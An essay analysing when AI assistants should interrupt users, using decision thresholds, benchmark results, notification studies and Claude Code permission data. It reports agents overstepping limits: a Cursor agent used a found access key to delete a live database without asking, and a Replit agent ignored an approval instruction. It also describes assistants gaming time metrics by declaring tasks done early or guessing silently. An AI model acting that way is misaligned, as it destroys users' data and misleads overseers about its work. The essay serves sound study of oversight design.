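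Whether the traveller lost more than 2.8 minutes with each return probably depends on what she was doing that afternoon. If she was clearing her inbox, she could pick up the next email within seconds and keep most of the 14 minutes. If she was halfway through a complicated contract and had to reread the same clause five times because of the assistant's messages, she might have done better to spend 25 minutes on the airline's website and then work undisturbed.

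## When an assistant should interrupt, and how to score it

An interruption that takes several minutes of the traveller's time may still be worth it if it saves her an hour at the airport. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for such cases. The system should estimate how likely the user is to want its help, then choose the option with the best expected result for them.

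He applied the rule to LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. Each time the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or filled one in for them to check.

The choice between interrupting and staying silent is the simplest case. Let *p* be the probability that the user needs the message, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose that a needed interruption adds no cost. Then:

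expected cost of interrupting = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected cost of staying silent = *p* × *M*

Interrupting costs less when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which gives the threshold:

interrupt if *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false alarm takes 2 minutes of the traveller's time, including getting back into her work. If her bag may be missing from the new ticket, and she would lose 60 minutes if she found out at the airport, the threshold for interrupting her is 2/62, or about 3%. If a slightly better seat may be free, and missing it would be as bad for her as losing 1 minute, the threshold is 2/3, or about 67%.

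Needed interruptions take time too, but the formula still works if *M* is the time the user saves minus the time the interruption takes. If every message takes 2 minutes and an unnoticed bag problem wastes 62, then *M* is 60 and the threshold stays the same.

The threshold also depends on what the user is doing. If the traveller is concentrating on a contract and a false alarm wastes 10 minutes of her time, the threshold for the bag warning rises to 10/70, or 14%. Horvitz adds that the threshold should fall when the user is in a hurry, because a miss then does more harm.

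The option of asking the user adds a second threshold. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to enter an appointment by hand, 10 minutes to undo an unwanted one and 1 minute to answer LookOut's question. Asking is better than doing nothing if 5*p* > 1, which means *p* is above 20%. Acting without asking is better than asking if 10(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* is above 90%.

Horvitz gave no figures on whether LookOut saved anyone time. The rule remains influential in research, but it is hard to tell whether companies follow it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* compared five widely used coding agents and found no public documentation that any of them calculates the cost of an interruption or treats silence as a deliberate choice. The agents may do so without their makers publishing it.

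### Nineteen false alarms in twenty

Suppose the assistant estimates a 5% chance of a missing bag. Interrupting loses the user an expected 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 minutes, and staying silent loses 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, so the assistant should send the warning. If it sends 20 such warnings, 19 will probably be unnecessary. Those 19 waste 38 minutes and the other one saves 60, so users save 22 minutes overall. A company that counted only false alarms would prefer an assistant that never sent the warning.

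Whether an interruption was unnecessary therefore has to depend on what the assistant knew, or could easily have found out, when it sent the message. By that standard, all 20 bag warnings were justified, but offering a better seat when there was a 5% chance the traveller would want it was unjustified, even if the traveller did want it.

This standard is easy to abuse, because an assistant could justify any message by overstating the probability of need. A single outcome can't show whether a warning was justified, but evaluators can check the estimates against the outcomes of many warnings. If the assistant estimates a 5% chance of need, about one in 20 of those warnings should prove necessary. If only one in 100 does, users lose 198 minutes to 100 warnings and save 60, and the assistant should stop sending them.

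A company could also exaggerate *M*, for example by claiming that each hotel offer saves the user an hour of searching. It should base *M* on evidence, such as how long people took to fix the problem when they discovered a missing bag by themselves.

The rule also treats each false alarm as a separate loss. But if the traveller ignores the twentieth warning because the first 19 were wrong, she loses the hour as well as the 38 minutes.

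### Precision, recall and false alarms

Most tests of proactive assistants score interruptions by precision, recall and F1, much as Ask-F1 scores clarifying questions. Precision is the share of interruptions that the user needed, and recall is the share of needed interruptions that the assistant made.

Suppose an assistant monitors 1,000 moments in a user's week, 20 of which call for a message. It interrupts 40 times, and 15 of those interruptions are needed. Its precision is 37.5% and its recall is 75%. Its false-alarm rate could be 62.5% (25 of the 40 interruptions) or 2.6% (25 of the 980 moments that didn't call for a message). Both measures are reasonable, but comparing one assistant's score on the first with another's score on the second would be misleading.

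F1 also depends on how often users need help. An assistant that speaks at every opportunity gets an F1 of 67% if users need help at half of those moments, but only 4% if they need it at one in 50.

ProactiveBench, a common benchmark based on sequences of user activity in coding, writing and daily life, barely penalizes an assistant for talking all the time, even though someone working with it all day would probably object. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 14 language models with a small separate model that decided when to speak and picked out the relevant files and web pages. This raised F1 by an average of 16.7 percentage points. But when the language models received the same context and spoke at every event, F1 was only 3.2 points lower than when the small model decided. The difference is small because most events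 in the training data count as calling for help.

Scores also depend heavily on the prompt and on who judges the answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a recall of 99% and a precision of 15% without the added model. Another study of the same benchmark, described below, reports about 73% for both.

Even when measured perfectly, precision and recall count a missed bag problem the same as a missed seat. A company could instead add up the minutes users lose to false alarms and misses. It could also vary the threshold, record how much the messages help and disturb users at each setting, and plot benefit against burden. An assistant with a higher curve helps more for the same disturbance. The company still has to choose a point on the curve, which again requires a judgment about *F* and *M*.

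### A threshold that depends on need

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, split the probability in Horvitz's rule into two: the chance that the user needs help and the chance that they would accept it. In the notation used above, their system speaks if:

probability of acceptance ≥ *F*/(*F* + probability of need × *M*)

The expected loss from speaking is the chance of refusal times *F*. The expected loss from silence is the chance that the user both needs the help and would accept it, times *M*. With *F* = 2, *M* = 60 and a 5% chance of need, the assistant should speak only if the chance of acceptance is at least 40%. If the chance of need is 50%, about a 6% chance of acceptance is enough.

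The formula doesn't penalize an offer that the user accepts without needing it. If the traveller clicks on the hotel offer out of curiosity and loses ten minutes, the offer doesn't count as a false alarm.

When the probability of acceptance is close to the threshold, PRISM has the model reason at greater length before deciding. This happens in about 11% of cases. In one test, this selective approach reduced the share of interruptions that were false alarms from 29% to 21%, and did better than having the model reason at length in every case.

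On ProactiveBench, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for PRISM reached a precision of 77% and a recall of 99%. Its larger teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 72% and 98%. GPT-4o, an older model with no special training for the task, had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 48%. Talking too much may be less typical of newer models, since Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro started with a recall of only 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 71%.

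A majority vote of three language models determined whether each intervention was needed and likely to be accepted. The vote agreed with a panel of seven volunteers on 89% of 229 sampled events. But the volunteers were judging other people's activity, so this agreement doesn't show whether the users themselves would have wanted the help.

It is also unclear which rule produced the results. Fu and colleagues invert a fraction when they convert their formula into odds, so the threshold rises with the need for help. According to an appendix, all reported results use this inverted version. With the values above, the threshold would be a 60% chance of acceptance when the chance of need is 5%, and 94% when it is 50%. Yet in the results, raising the penalty for false alarms reduced both false alarms and recall, as the correct formula predicts and the inverted one does not. The scores may well be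 right, but they are poor evidence for the formula.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Before Fu and colleagues trained the model, a fixed threshold of 50% gave an F1 of 81%, compared with 70% for the threshold that varied with need. Even after correction, the estimated probability of need was off by about 12 percentage points on average. That may be good enough for the seat offer, whose threshold is 67%. For the bag warning, 12 points is four times the threshold, so the assistant could easily interrupt or stay silent when it shouldn't.

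Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the harm from a miss or a false alarm as fixed, although a miss does more harm near a deadline and a false alarm does less when the user is visibly stuck. They also suggest exempting critical security warnings from the rule.

### When to speak in a group chat

An assistant can often hold a message worth sending until a better moment, but the threshold covers only whether to speak now or stay silent.

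*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find that moment. In the study, 89 people chatted in groups of two to four to plan a trip or event, or to discuss a research topic. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their group, such as the prices of cheaper restaurants. Each member then marked the best place in the conversation for a message and the range of acceptable places, or said that it shouldn't appear at all.

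The groups agreed on the best place for only 30% of the messages. The earliest and latest choices were no more than two turns (messages in the chat) apart for half of them, but at least 19 turns apart for one in ten. People were much more flexible about which places they would accept, and 77% of the messages had at least one place that suited everyone. When participants saw the others' choices and could revise their own, they kept 85% of the best places they reconsidered.

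They tended to agree when a message answered a direct question, for example about a bus fare. They disagreed more when a message could be useful at several points. One snack suggestion would have fitted when food first came up or when the group returned to the subject much later. A benchmark with a single correct answer would have counted one of these choices as a mistake.

Wang and colleagues then gave 15 models the same messages to place. The table shows how often the models' choices matched at least one participant's.

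| | Best place | Acceptable place |
|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding turn by turn | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outsiders, deciding turn by turn | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The models placed messages well when they were given the rest of the conversation, but not when they had to decide live. In the live test, 46% of their messages came before anyone would have wanted them, and only 1% came too late for everyone. Their written reasoning may explain this, since it justified speaking by the message's relevance in 93% of cases and almost never discussed waiting.

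The participants chose with hindsight, which no live assistant has, so the outsiders' 24% is a fairer standard than 100%. The outsiders made only 192 placements, so their lead over the average model may be due to chance. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched a best place 33% of the time.

The benchmark provides little evidence about when to stay silent. Participants had written the messages because they seemed helpful, and only 4% of the judgments were that a message shouldn't appear. The benchmark also doesn't count the time a group loses to an interruption. If a warning could help only one of four people, and the other three lose 2 minutes each whether or not it helps, the 3% threshold rises to about 13%.

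### Programmers with a proactive assistant

*Assistance or Disruption?* compared three versions of an AI programming partner. The first responded only when the programmer prompted it. The second could also step in unprompted. The third could too, and it showed what it was working on through a visible cursor and separate discussion threads. Each of the 18 participants used all three versions, on different small Python projects with a 30-minute limit.

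| | Only when prompted | Proactive | Proactive and visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Seconds to interpret each response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |

Making the AI's activity visible seemed to reduce disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant. People understood each response about 15 seconds faster when the AI was proactive. Over around 16 exchanges per task, that could have saved about 4 minutes, but tasks took 17 minutes on average and did not become significantly shorter. The proactive versions may have led to more exchanges, or 18 people may have been too few to detect a saving. Several participants still described proactive help as more efficient.

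The study recorded 398 proactive interventions. Participants engaged with 53% of them, for example by replying or using the code, and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The remaining 12% were disruptions, in which people turned to the AI's contribution, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it.

Whether participants engaged depended heavily on why the assistant stepped in. They engaged with two thirds of the interventions made after they ran their program. They ignored about half of those made when they finished a block of code, many of which only acknowledged the code and asked whether they needed more help. Participants confirmed that they were often thinking hard during long pauses.

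In a five-day field study by Kuo and colleagues, programmers took up 52% of the offers made after a commit, but taking up an offer only meant opening it, so the rate is weak evidence that the offers were useful. Of the 15 people who completed the final survey, 10 said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 4 rated them as reliable. One complained that the assistant had presented a summary of a commit's changes as suggestions, though opening that review would have counted as a success.

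People who disliked the assistant may also have dropped out of the data. The number of computers in active use fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, while the take-up rates stayed roughly stable. The average of 45 seconds that programmers needed to interpret a proactive suggestion covers only suggestions they went on to accept or copy, and leaves out the time they spent on those they rejected.

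### What clicks and silence leave out

Accepting an offer doesn't reliably show that the interruption was needed, though acceptance is a tempting label because a company can log it automatically. People may accept because "yes" is the quickest way to dismiss the offer, or because they want to find out what it is. In one of PRISM's tests, a version that used only the probability of acceptance had a precision of 46%, compared with 77% for the full system. Fu and colleagues explain that people often accept suggestions that are helpful but badly timed.

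People can also benefit from a message without accepting it. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people wrote for a week with AI partners that offered suggestions in a side panel. The writers often ignored suggestions to avoid losing their flow, and sometimes used one as inspiration without asking the AI to change the text. For example, a writer might read that a claim lacks evidence and add their own example without clicking on anything. In early interviews for Kuo and colleagues' study, programmers said they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved of the suggestions.

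A higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that people accept more suggestions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites an experiment in which delaying code suggestions according to programmers' feedback raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6% and cut wasted calls to the model by 75%. If the wasted calls were the rejected suggestions, then for every 95 suggestions programmers rejected and 5 they accepted before the change, they would have rejected about 24 and still accepted about 5 afterwards. Sparing them about 70 interruptions would be a real improvement, but the assistant wouldn't have given them four times as much useful help.

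The biggest gap in acceptance data is misses, the times when an assistant should have spoken but stayed silent. The user has nothing to accept or reject at those times, so an assistant that speaks once a month and is always right has a perfect acceptance rate.

LookOut had a partial solution. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it recorded that message as one that called for scheduling, whether or not it had offered help. A modern assistant could detect that the traveller had gone to the airline's website to add her bag. This works only if users discover the problem themselves and solve it where the assistant can observe what they do.

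Another option is to ask people whether they needed help. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) had 32 people answer knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while a system tried to detect when they were struggling from skin measurements and mouse movements. A survey after every question asked whether they had needed help, so the researchers could count misses as well as false alarms. When the system adapted its timing to people's reactions, it missed 22.9% of the cases in which they needed help, versus 50.9% in a comparison condition. Accuracy rose from 41% to 62%.

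Outside an experiment, asking users about every possible interruption would annoy them, and they don't always know that they needed help. A company could instead send a small random share of the harmless messages its assistant would normally hold back. If the assistant suppresses 10,000 of these a week, the company could send 100 and find out how many were useful. Three useful messages would suggest that the assistant was suppressing about 300 useful ones a week.

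But three in 100 is also a plausible result if the true share is 1% or 6%. For a warning with a threshold of 3%, the company would need thousands of test messages to know whether the true share was above or below that, and nearly all of those messages would be false alarms.

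## What happens when alerts and check-ins are removed

Researchers have tested whether removing email and phone notifications gives people more attention for their work. It might not, even if an interruption can take several minutes of their time.

### A week without email alerts

In *Notifications and Awareness* (2010), Iqbal and Horvitz asked 20 colleagues at Microsoft, all Outlook users, to turn off email alerts for a week. A logging program recorded that week and the normal week before it.

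| Average | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to Outlook per hour | 21.9 | 19.3 |
| Length of a visit that no alert had prompted | 134 s | 150 s |
| Share of computer time spent in Outlook | 30.5% | 31.7% |
| Share spent in the main programs for their job | 33.2% | 34.8% |
| Switches between programs per minute | 1.05 | 0.97 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. One likely reason is that alerts had caused few of the visits. People received about three alerts an hour. Sixteen of them went straight to Outlook after about a quarter of their alerts, and the other four never did. That comes to less than one visit an hour out of nearly 22, so turning off the alerts could directly prevent only about 4% of visits. Those visits were also short, at 75 seconds on average.

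Individual results varied widely around the averages. Without alerts, 12 of the 20 participants checked their email less often, by an average of 41%, and the other eight checked more often, by an average of 131%. These eight made more long visits, but their glances of under 10 seconds did not increase. One participant suggested that people in this group were catching up on news that the alerts would have given them.

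This split is weaker evidence than it looks. People's email varies from week to week, so some would have checked more in the second week and some less even if the alerts had made no difference. Sorting people by the direction of their change guarantees two groups with opposite trends. The study had no comparison group that kept its alerts, which would have shown how much of the change was normal. The survey gives the split some support, since 7 of the 18 people who answered thought they had checked more without alerts and 6 thought they had checked less.

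Seventeen of the 18 participants wanted their alerts back. One planned to use them again despite admitting, "I know I am more productive when I don't". Another had repeatedly fallen hours behind in replying to colleagues abroad. But Iqbal and Horvitz recruited only people who had alerts turned on, so the survey leaves out employees who had already decided they were better off without them.

### Notifications three times a day, or never

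Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues ran a larger experiment with random assignment in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019). They recruited 237 smartphone owners in India and installed an app that controlled when notifications appeared. After a normal week, each person spent two weeks receiving notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or not at all. People could still open any app to look for messages.

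The table shows average answers to daily questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and how often people unlocked their phones.

| | As usual | Every hour | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Found it easy to concentrate | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Felt productive | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Felt stressed | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
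| Felt anxious | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |

People who received their notifications in three batches a day did best. They concentrated better, felt less stressed and unlocked their phones about a third less often than people with normal notifications. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other significant effect. People who received no notifications felt the least interrupted, but they became more anxious and didn't concentrate significantly better.

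Fitz and colleagues suggest that worrying about missed messages took up the attention that turning off notifications had freed. The app also didn't let people change its settings, which may have added to their anxiety. But the group that got notifications in three batches worried just as much about missing them without becoming significantly more anxious, perhaps because they knew when the next batch would arrive.

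The study compared each of the three new schedules with normal notifications on 28 outcomes, without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about four significant results among these 84 comparisons. The study found 19, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it may explain some individual results. Nearly all the outcomes were self-reported. When the researchers asked participants several weeks later whether the experiment had made them more attentive or less stressed, the participants didn't report noticing these effects.

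### Checking without being prompted

*Beyond the Buzz* (2025) again tested turning off all notifications, in a randomized trial with 205 people. According to BGR's *Here's How Distracting Your Phone Notifications Really Are (According To Science)*, they were Android users aged 18 to 30, and half of them kept notifications off for a week. An app logged everyone's phone use.

Turning off notifications did not change how often people checked their phones or how long they used them. It also had no detectable effect on how productive, distracted or in control they felt. They did feel that checking had become less of a habit, which fits a result from India, where people without notifications were more likely to say they had picked up their phones for a specific reason. But they were also more afraid of missing out.

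Complete silence did not significantly reduce how often people checked, on average, in any of the three studies. In both randomized trials, it made people worry more about what they were missing. This makes sense if people check partly to find out whether anything has happened, because without alerts they have to look to know. The checking result also fits Mark and colleagues' finding that office workers often interrupt themselves.

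The studies differ too much to give a single figure for the effect of turning alerts off. One covered work email on office computers, where a late reply can hold up a colleague, while the other two covered all phone alerts, including messages from friends and advertising. All three lasted only a week or two, and none measured how much work people finished or how good it was. *Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* describes an experiment with a more favourable result, in which 221 university students reported being less inattentive when they turned alerts off. But they also kept their phones out of reach, which could explain part of the improvement.

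A count of interruptions can fall to zero while people look away from their work as often as before. Suppose the traveller's assistant rebooked her flight without messaging her, and she opened the chat six times to see whether it had finished. Its interruption count would be zero, but she would have left her work seven times, including once to make the request. A company should therefore also count how often users open the assistant to check on a task without having received a message.

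### Why an agent's question differs from an email alert

None of these studies involved an AI assistant, so applying them to an agent's check-ins is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for progress reports, because a message that a booking is finished works much like an email alert, and someone who doesn't get it will probably check for themselves.

The inference is much weaker for questions and requests for approval. When someone turns off email alerts, the email still arrives and waits for them. When a company removes an agent's question about an extra $90, the agent alone decides about the money. Removing the question therefore affects the result of the task as well as the user's time.

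Batching, the most successful treatment in India, also works badly for questions that hold up a task. Suppose the traveller received her assistant's messages at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. The questions it asked at 2:03 p.m. would reach her at 3:00. If she answered in 3 minutes and the assistant again took 7 to find a flight, its question about the $90 would be ready at 3:10 but wouldn't reach her until 9:00. By then it would probably be too late to fly that evening. Batches suit hotel offers and weekly summaries, which lose little by waiting. If an assistant has to hold its questions for a batch, it should at least include every question it can foresee in the first one.

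### When people stop reading the warnings

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact badly, but doctors can override a warning and prescribe the drug anyway. Hospitals have long had a problem with alert fatigue, in which people see so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they stop responding even to the important ones.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were right, since a patient may, for example, already have taken the drug without trouble. When pharmacists and doctors later reviewed the overrides, they judged between 29% and 100% appropriate, depending on the study. But all five studies that examined patients' outcomes linked inappropriate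 overrides to more harm from drugs.

A high override rate therefore doesn't show which alerts are useless. In one of the studies reviewed, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of drug interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides. For every 100 alerts of each type, doctors wrongly dismissed about 6 allergy alerts and 53 interaction alerts.

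The override rate doesn't measure fatigue either. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews, only one of which defined how to measure alert fatigue, and that one used the number of alerts. The paper points out that if doctors override some types of alert much more than others, they may be choosing among them, even if badly. Clearer warnings might then help more than fewer warnings. The paper proposes measuring fatigue as a lasting fall, from an earlier baseline, in the share of alerts that people respond to appropriately.

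Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for signs of fatigue in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Besides drug alerts, their software showed reminders about routine care such as vaccinations. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any one of them. Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

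If the additional reminders caused the whole drop, adding reminders could reduce the number that clinicians accept. A clinician who gets 3 reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With 4 reminders, the rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with 5 it falls to 9.8%, or 0.49. But the clinicians with more reminders may also have had sicker patients and less time for each reminder, which could explain some of the drop.

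Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert over time. Acceptance of six new reminders didn't steadily decline after their introduction. This suggests that the number of alerts people receive matters more than how long they have been seeing each one, though six reminders are a small sample.

Too few alerts can also tire people. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported fatigue when the system lacked alerts they needed and they had to search for the information by hand. One doctor wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much time keeping track of that.

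### Approving 97% of prompts

Coding agents have much of this problem too. Claude Code can ask the user to approve or reject a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

The approval rate doesn't show that the prompts are useless, because a careful user and one who rejects commands at random can have the same rate. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, 30 of which are dangerous. A perfectly careful user would approve the other 970, or 97%. A user who rejected 30 commands at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only about one of the dangerous ones.

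Prompts can also be worthwhile when nearly every command is safe. Suppose only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, but repairing the damage would take two working days, or 960 minutes. If each prompt takes 5 seconds, 1,000 prompts take 83 minutes. A user who reliably caught the dangerous command would save far more time than the prompts took, despite approving 99.9% of them.

Most users probably aren't that reliable. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the example above, a 17% chance of catching the dangerous command saves an expected 163 minutes, which justifies 83 minutes of prompts, but a 5% chance saves only 48 minutes, which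 does not.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. But they were working in a test environment, where losing a file would not have hurt them, so people may well be more attentive to their own projects. The fall over a session isn't clear proof of fatigue, because testers who click through quickly would presumably see more prompts, and some of those who had seen 50 may have been careless from the start.

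Users pay attention to some check-ins. When Claude Code presents a plan and asks for approval, they reject 39% of the plans. A plan probably gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and a rejection may only mean that they want a small change. But this suggests that people read a check-in when it contains a real decision, even if they approve nearly everything else.

People who get too many prompts often turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (text commands that can change almost anything on a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. A company that treats prompts as a safeguard should also measure how many users have disabled them.

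Auto mode is Anthropic's response to this. It replaces most prompts with a second AI system that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. The testers rejected only 6 of the commands it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still let 11% of dangerous commands through.

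Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and flagged sessions aren't typical, so the difference may partly reflect who used auto mode and for what. Anthropic sells the product, and it doesn't report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in the test with the paid testers. Without that figure, readers can't tell how well auto mode distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones, because a checker can catch more dangerous commands simply by blocking more of everything.

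### How often agents stop and users step in

People can supervise an agent by approving each action beforehand or by interrupting it while it works. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% among those who had reached 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

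Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since the most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Pu and colleagues' interviews showed that watching also takes active time.

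The number of interventions can fall because an agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the success rate had stayed the same or fallen, the same decline might have meant that people had stopped paying attention. Researchers need to measure results as well as interventions to distinguish between these explanations.

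Most of what agents do needs no approval. Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Claude classified the actions and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would stop once every 125 actions on average, which might be rare enough for people to read each request. But the agent would have to recognise those actions first, and some technically reversible actions still take days to undo.

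Anthropic says in a separate account of Claude's training that it puts the model in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. It says the difficulty is getting the model to pause neither too often nor too rarely.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. This account comes from a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

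According to Gizmochina, the agent was working in a test environment when it found that its login credentials didn't match. Without asking Crane what to do, it searched the company's code, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send a command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The command deleted a storage volume that held live customer data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the command also wiped the backups on the volume and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

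It would have been ordinary for the agent to ask about the credentials. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, 12% of the agent's stops are requests for missing credentials or access. Crane might have needed 2 minutes to answer, while not asking risked a 30-hour outage. With those figures, under the threshold rule from the previous section, the agent should have asked if the chance of such an outage was above about 1 in 900.

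The agent's failure to ask first was only part of the cause. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent for the lost data. A key found in an unrelated file was enough to delete live data, and the backups were stored on the volume they were meant to protect. Changing either would have limited the damage from any careless command, including one typed by a person. These reports don't connect the agent's behaviour to any metric or reward, so the case isn't evidence that a company trained it to ask less.

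Crane also couldn't have counted on stepping in, because nobody can read, understand and stop a command within nine seconds. An approval prompt would have helped only if he had read it, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Even a direct instruction isn't always enough. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted a live database after its user, Jason Lemkin, told it not to proceed without human approval. Withholding a permission prevents the agent from using it by mistake, even if the agent doesn't follow instructions.

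A company that wants to remove check-ins could first make harmful actions impossible or easy to undo, and then keep the questions that only the user can answer. To find out whether people still read those questions, it could occasionally replace one with a harmless fake that they should reject, as Anthropic did with its testers. The share of fakes they reject is a much better measure of a check-in than the share of questions they approve. The fakes would have to be rare because each one is an unnecessary interruption.

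## How time metrics can be gamed, and what limits it

Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of its assistant. Version A asks one question per task, takes 11 recorded minutes of the user's time and makes no errors. Version B asks no questions and takes 10 recorded minutes, but in 10% of tasks it makes an error that the user doesn't notice and that later takes 30 minutes to fix. B looks a minute faster in the company's records. With the errors included, B takes 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 13 minutes per task on average, compared with 11 for A.

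A isn't ideal either, since nine out of ten of its questions don't prevent an error. Suppose version C could identify the fifth of tasks in which an error was at all likely, and asked its one-minute question only in those.

| Version | Asks a question in | Recorded minutes | Minutes including errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | every task | 11 | 11 |
| C | one task in five | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| B | no task | 10 | 13 |

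A company that tries to shorten A's recorded time will at first improve A by dropping needless questions. But the company can't tell from the recorded times that it should stop at C. Going on to B cuts the recorded time by another 0.2 minutes, but takes users 2.8 minutes more.

The company doesn't have to discover every error to avoid this mistake. If it finds out about a share *f* of them, B's recorded time rises to 10 + 3*f* minutes, which is more than A's 11 as soon as *f* is above one third. (B might really be better if it made fewer errors. At 30 minutes each, it beats A if it errs in fewer than one task in 30.)

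### How a company ends up with B

Goodhart's law applies to time metrics as well as message counts, and training is the most direct way a time metric can be gamed. If developers include recorded time in the training score, the model can learn to skip questions because doing so raises the score, even though nobody wanted that.

A company can also shorten its measured times without changing the model, for example by testing several sets of instructions or limits on questions and keeping whichever gives the shortest times. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on incomplete instructions in several harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents asked for clarification at an average rate of 26.6% in one harness and 8.5 to 10.7% in the others. The benchmark estimates that clarification would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was incomplete and 8 when the context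 was. A team that chose the harness with the fewest questions could therefore lower its success rate considerably without changing the model. Instructions can also affect how long a model keeps asking questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that telling a model how many turns it has can change when it stops.

A company can also report a larger saving by changing only how it defines the time a task takes. If the task takes 25 minutes by hand, B's makers can report a saving of 60% by counting only the time until B delivers its result. Including the time lost to errors, B saves 48% and A saves 56%. A better training score doesn't prevent this, so a company should settle its definitions before it sees the results and let someone outside check the figures.

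### Shortcuts seen and shortcuts predicted

The easiest way to game a measure differs from one measure to the next. In the table, "observed" means that researchers or users have seen assistants show the behavior, whether or not the measure was the reason.

| Measure | Cheapest way to improve it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the assistant reports success | Declare the task done early | Observed |
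| Number of questions | Guess silently | Observed, also in training experiments |
| Number of messages that contain questions | Pack several questions into one message | Observed |
| Active time | Leave the checking to the user, who may skip it | Observed |
| Number of interruptions | Bury a warning in a summary | Predicted |
| Average time per completed task | Refuse slow tasks | Predicted |

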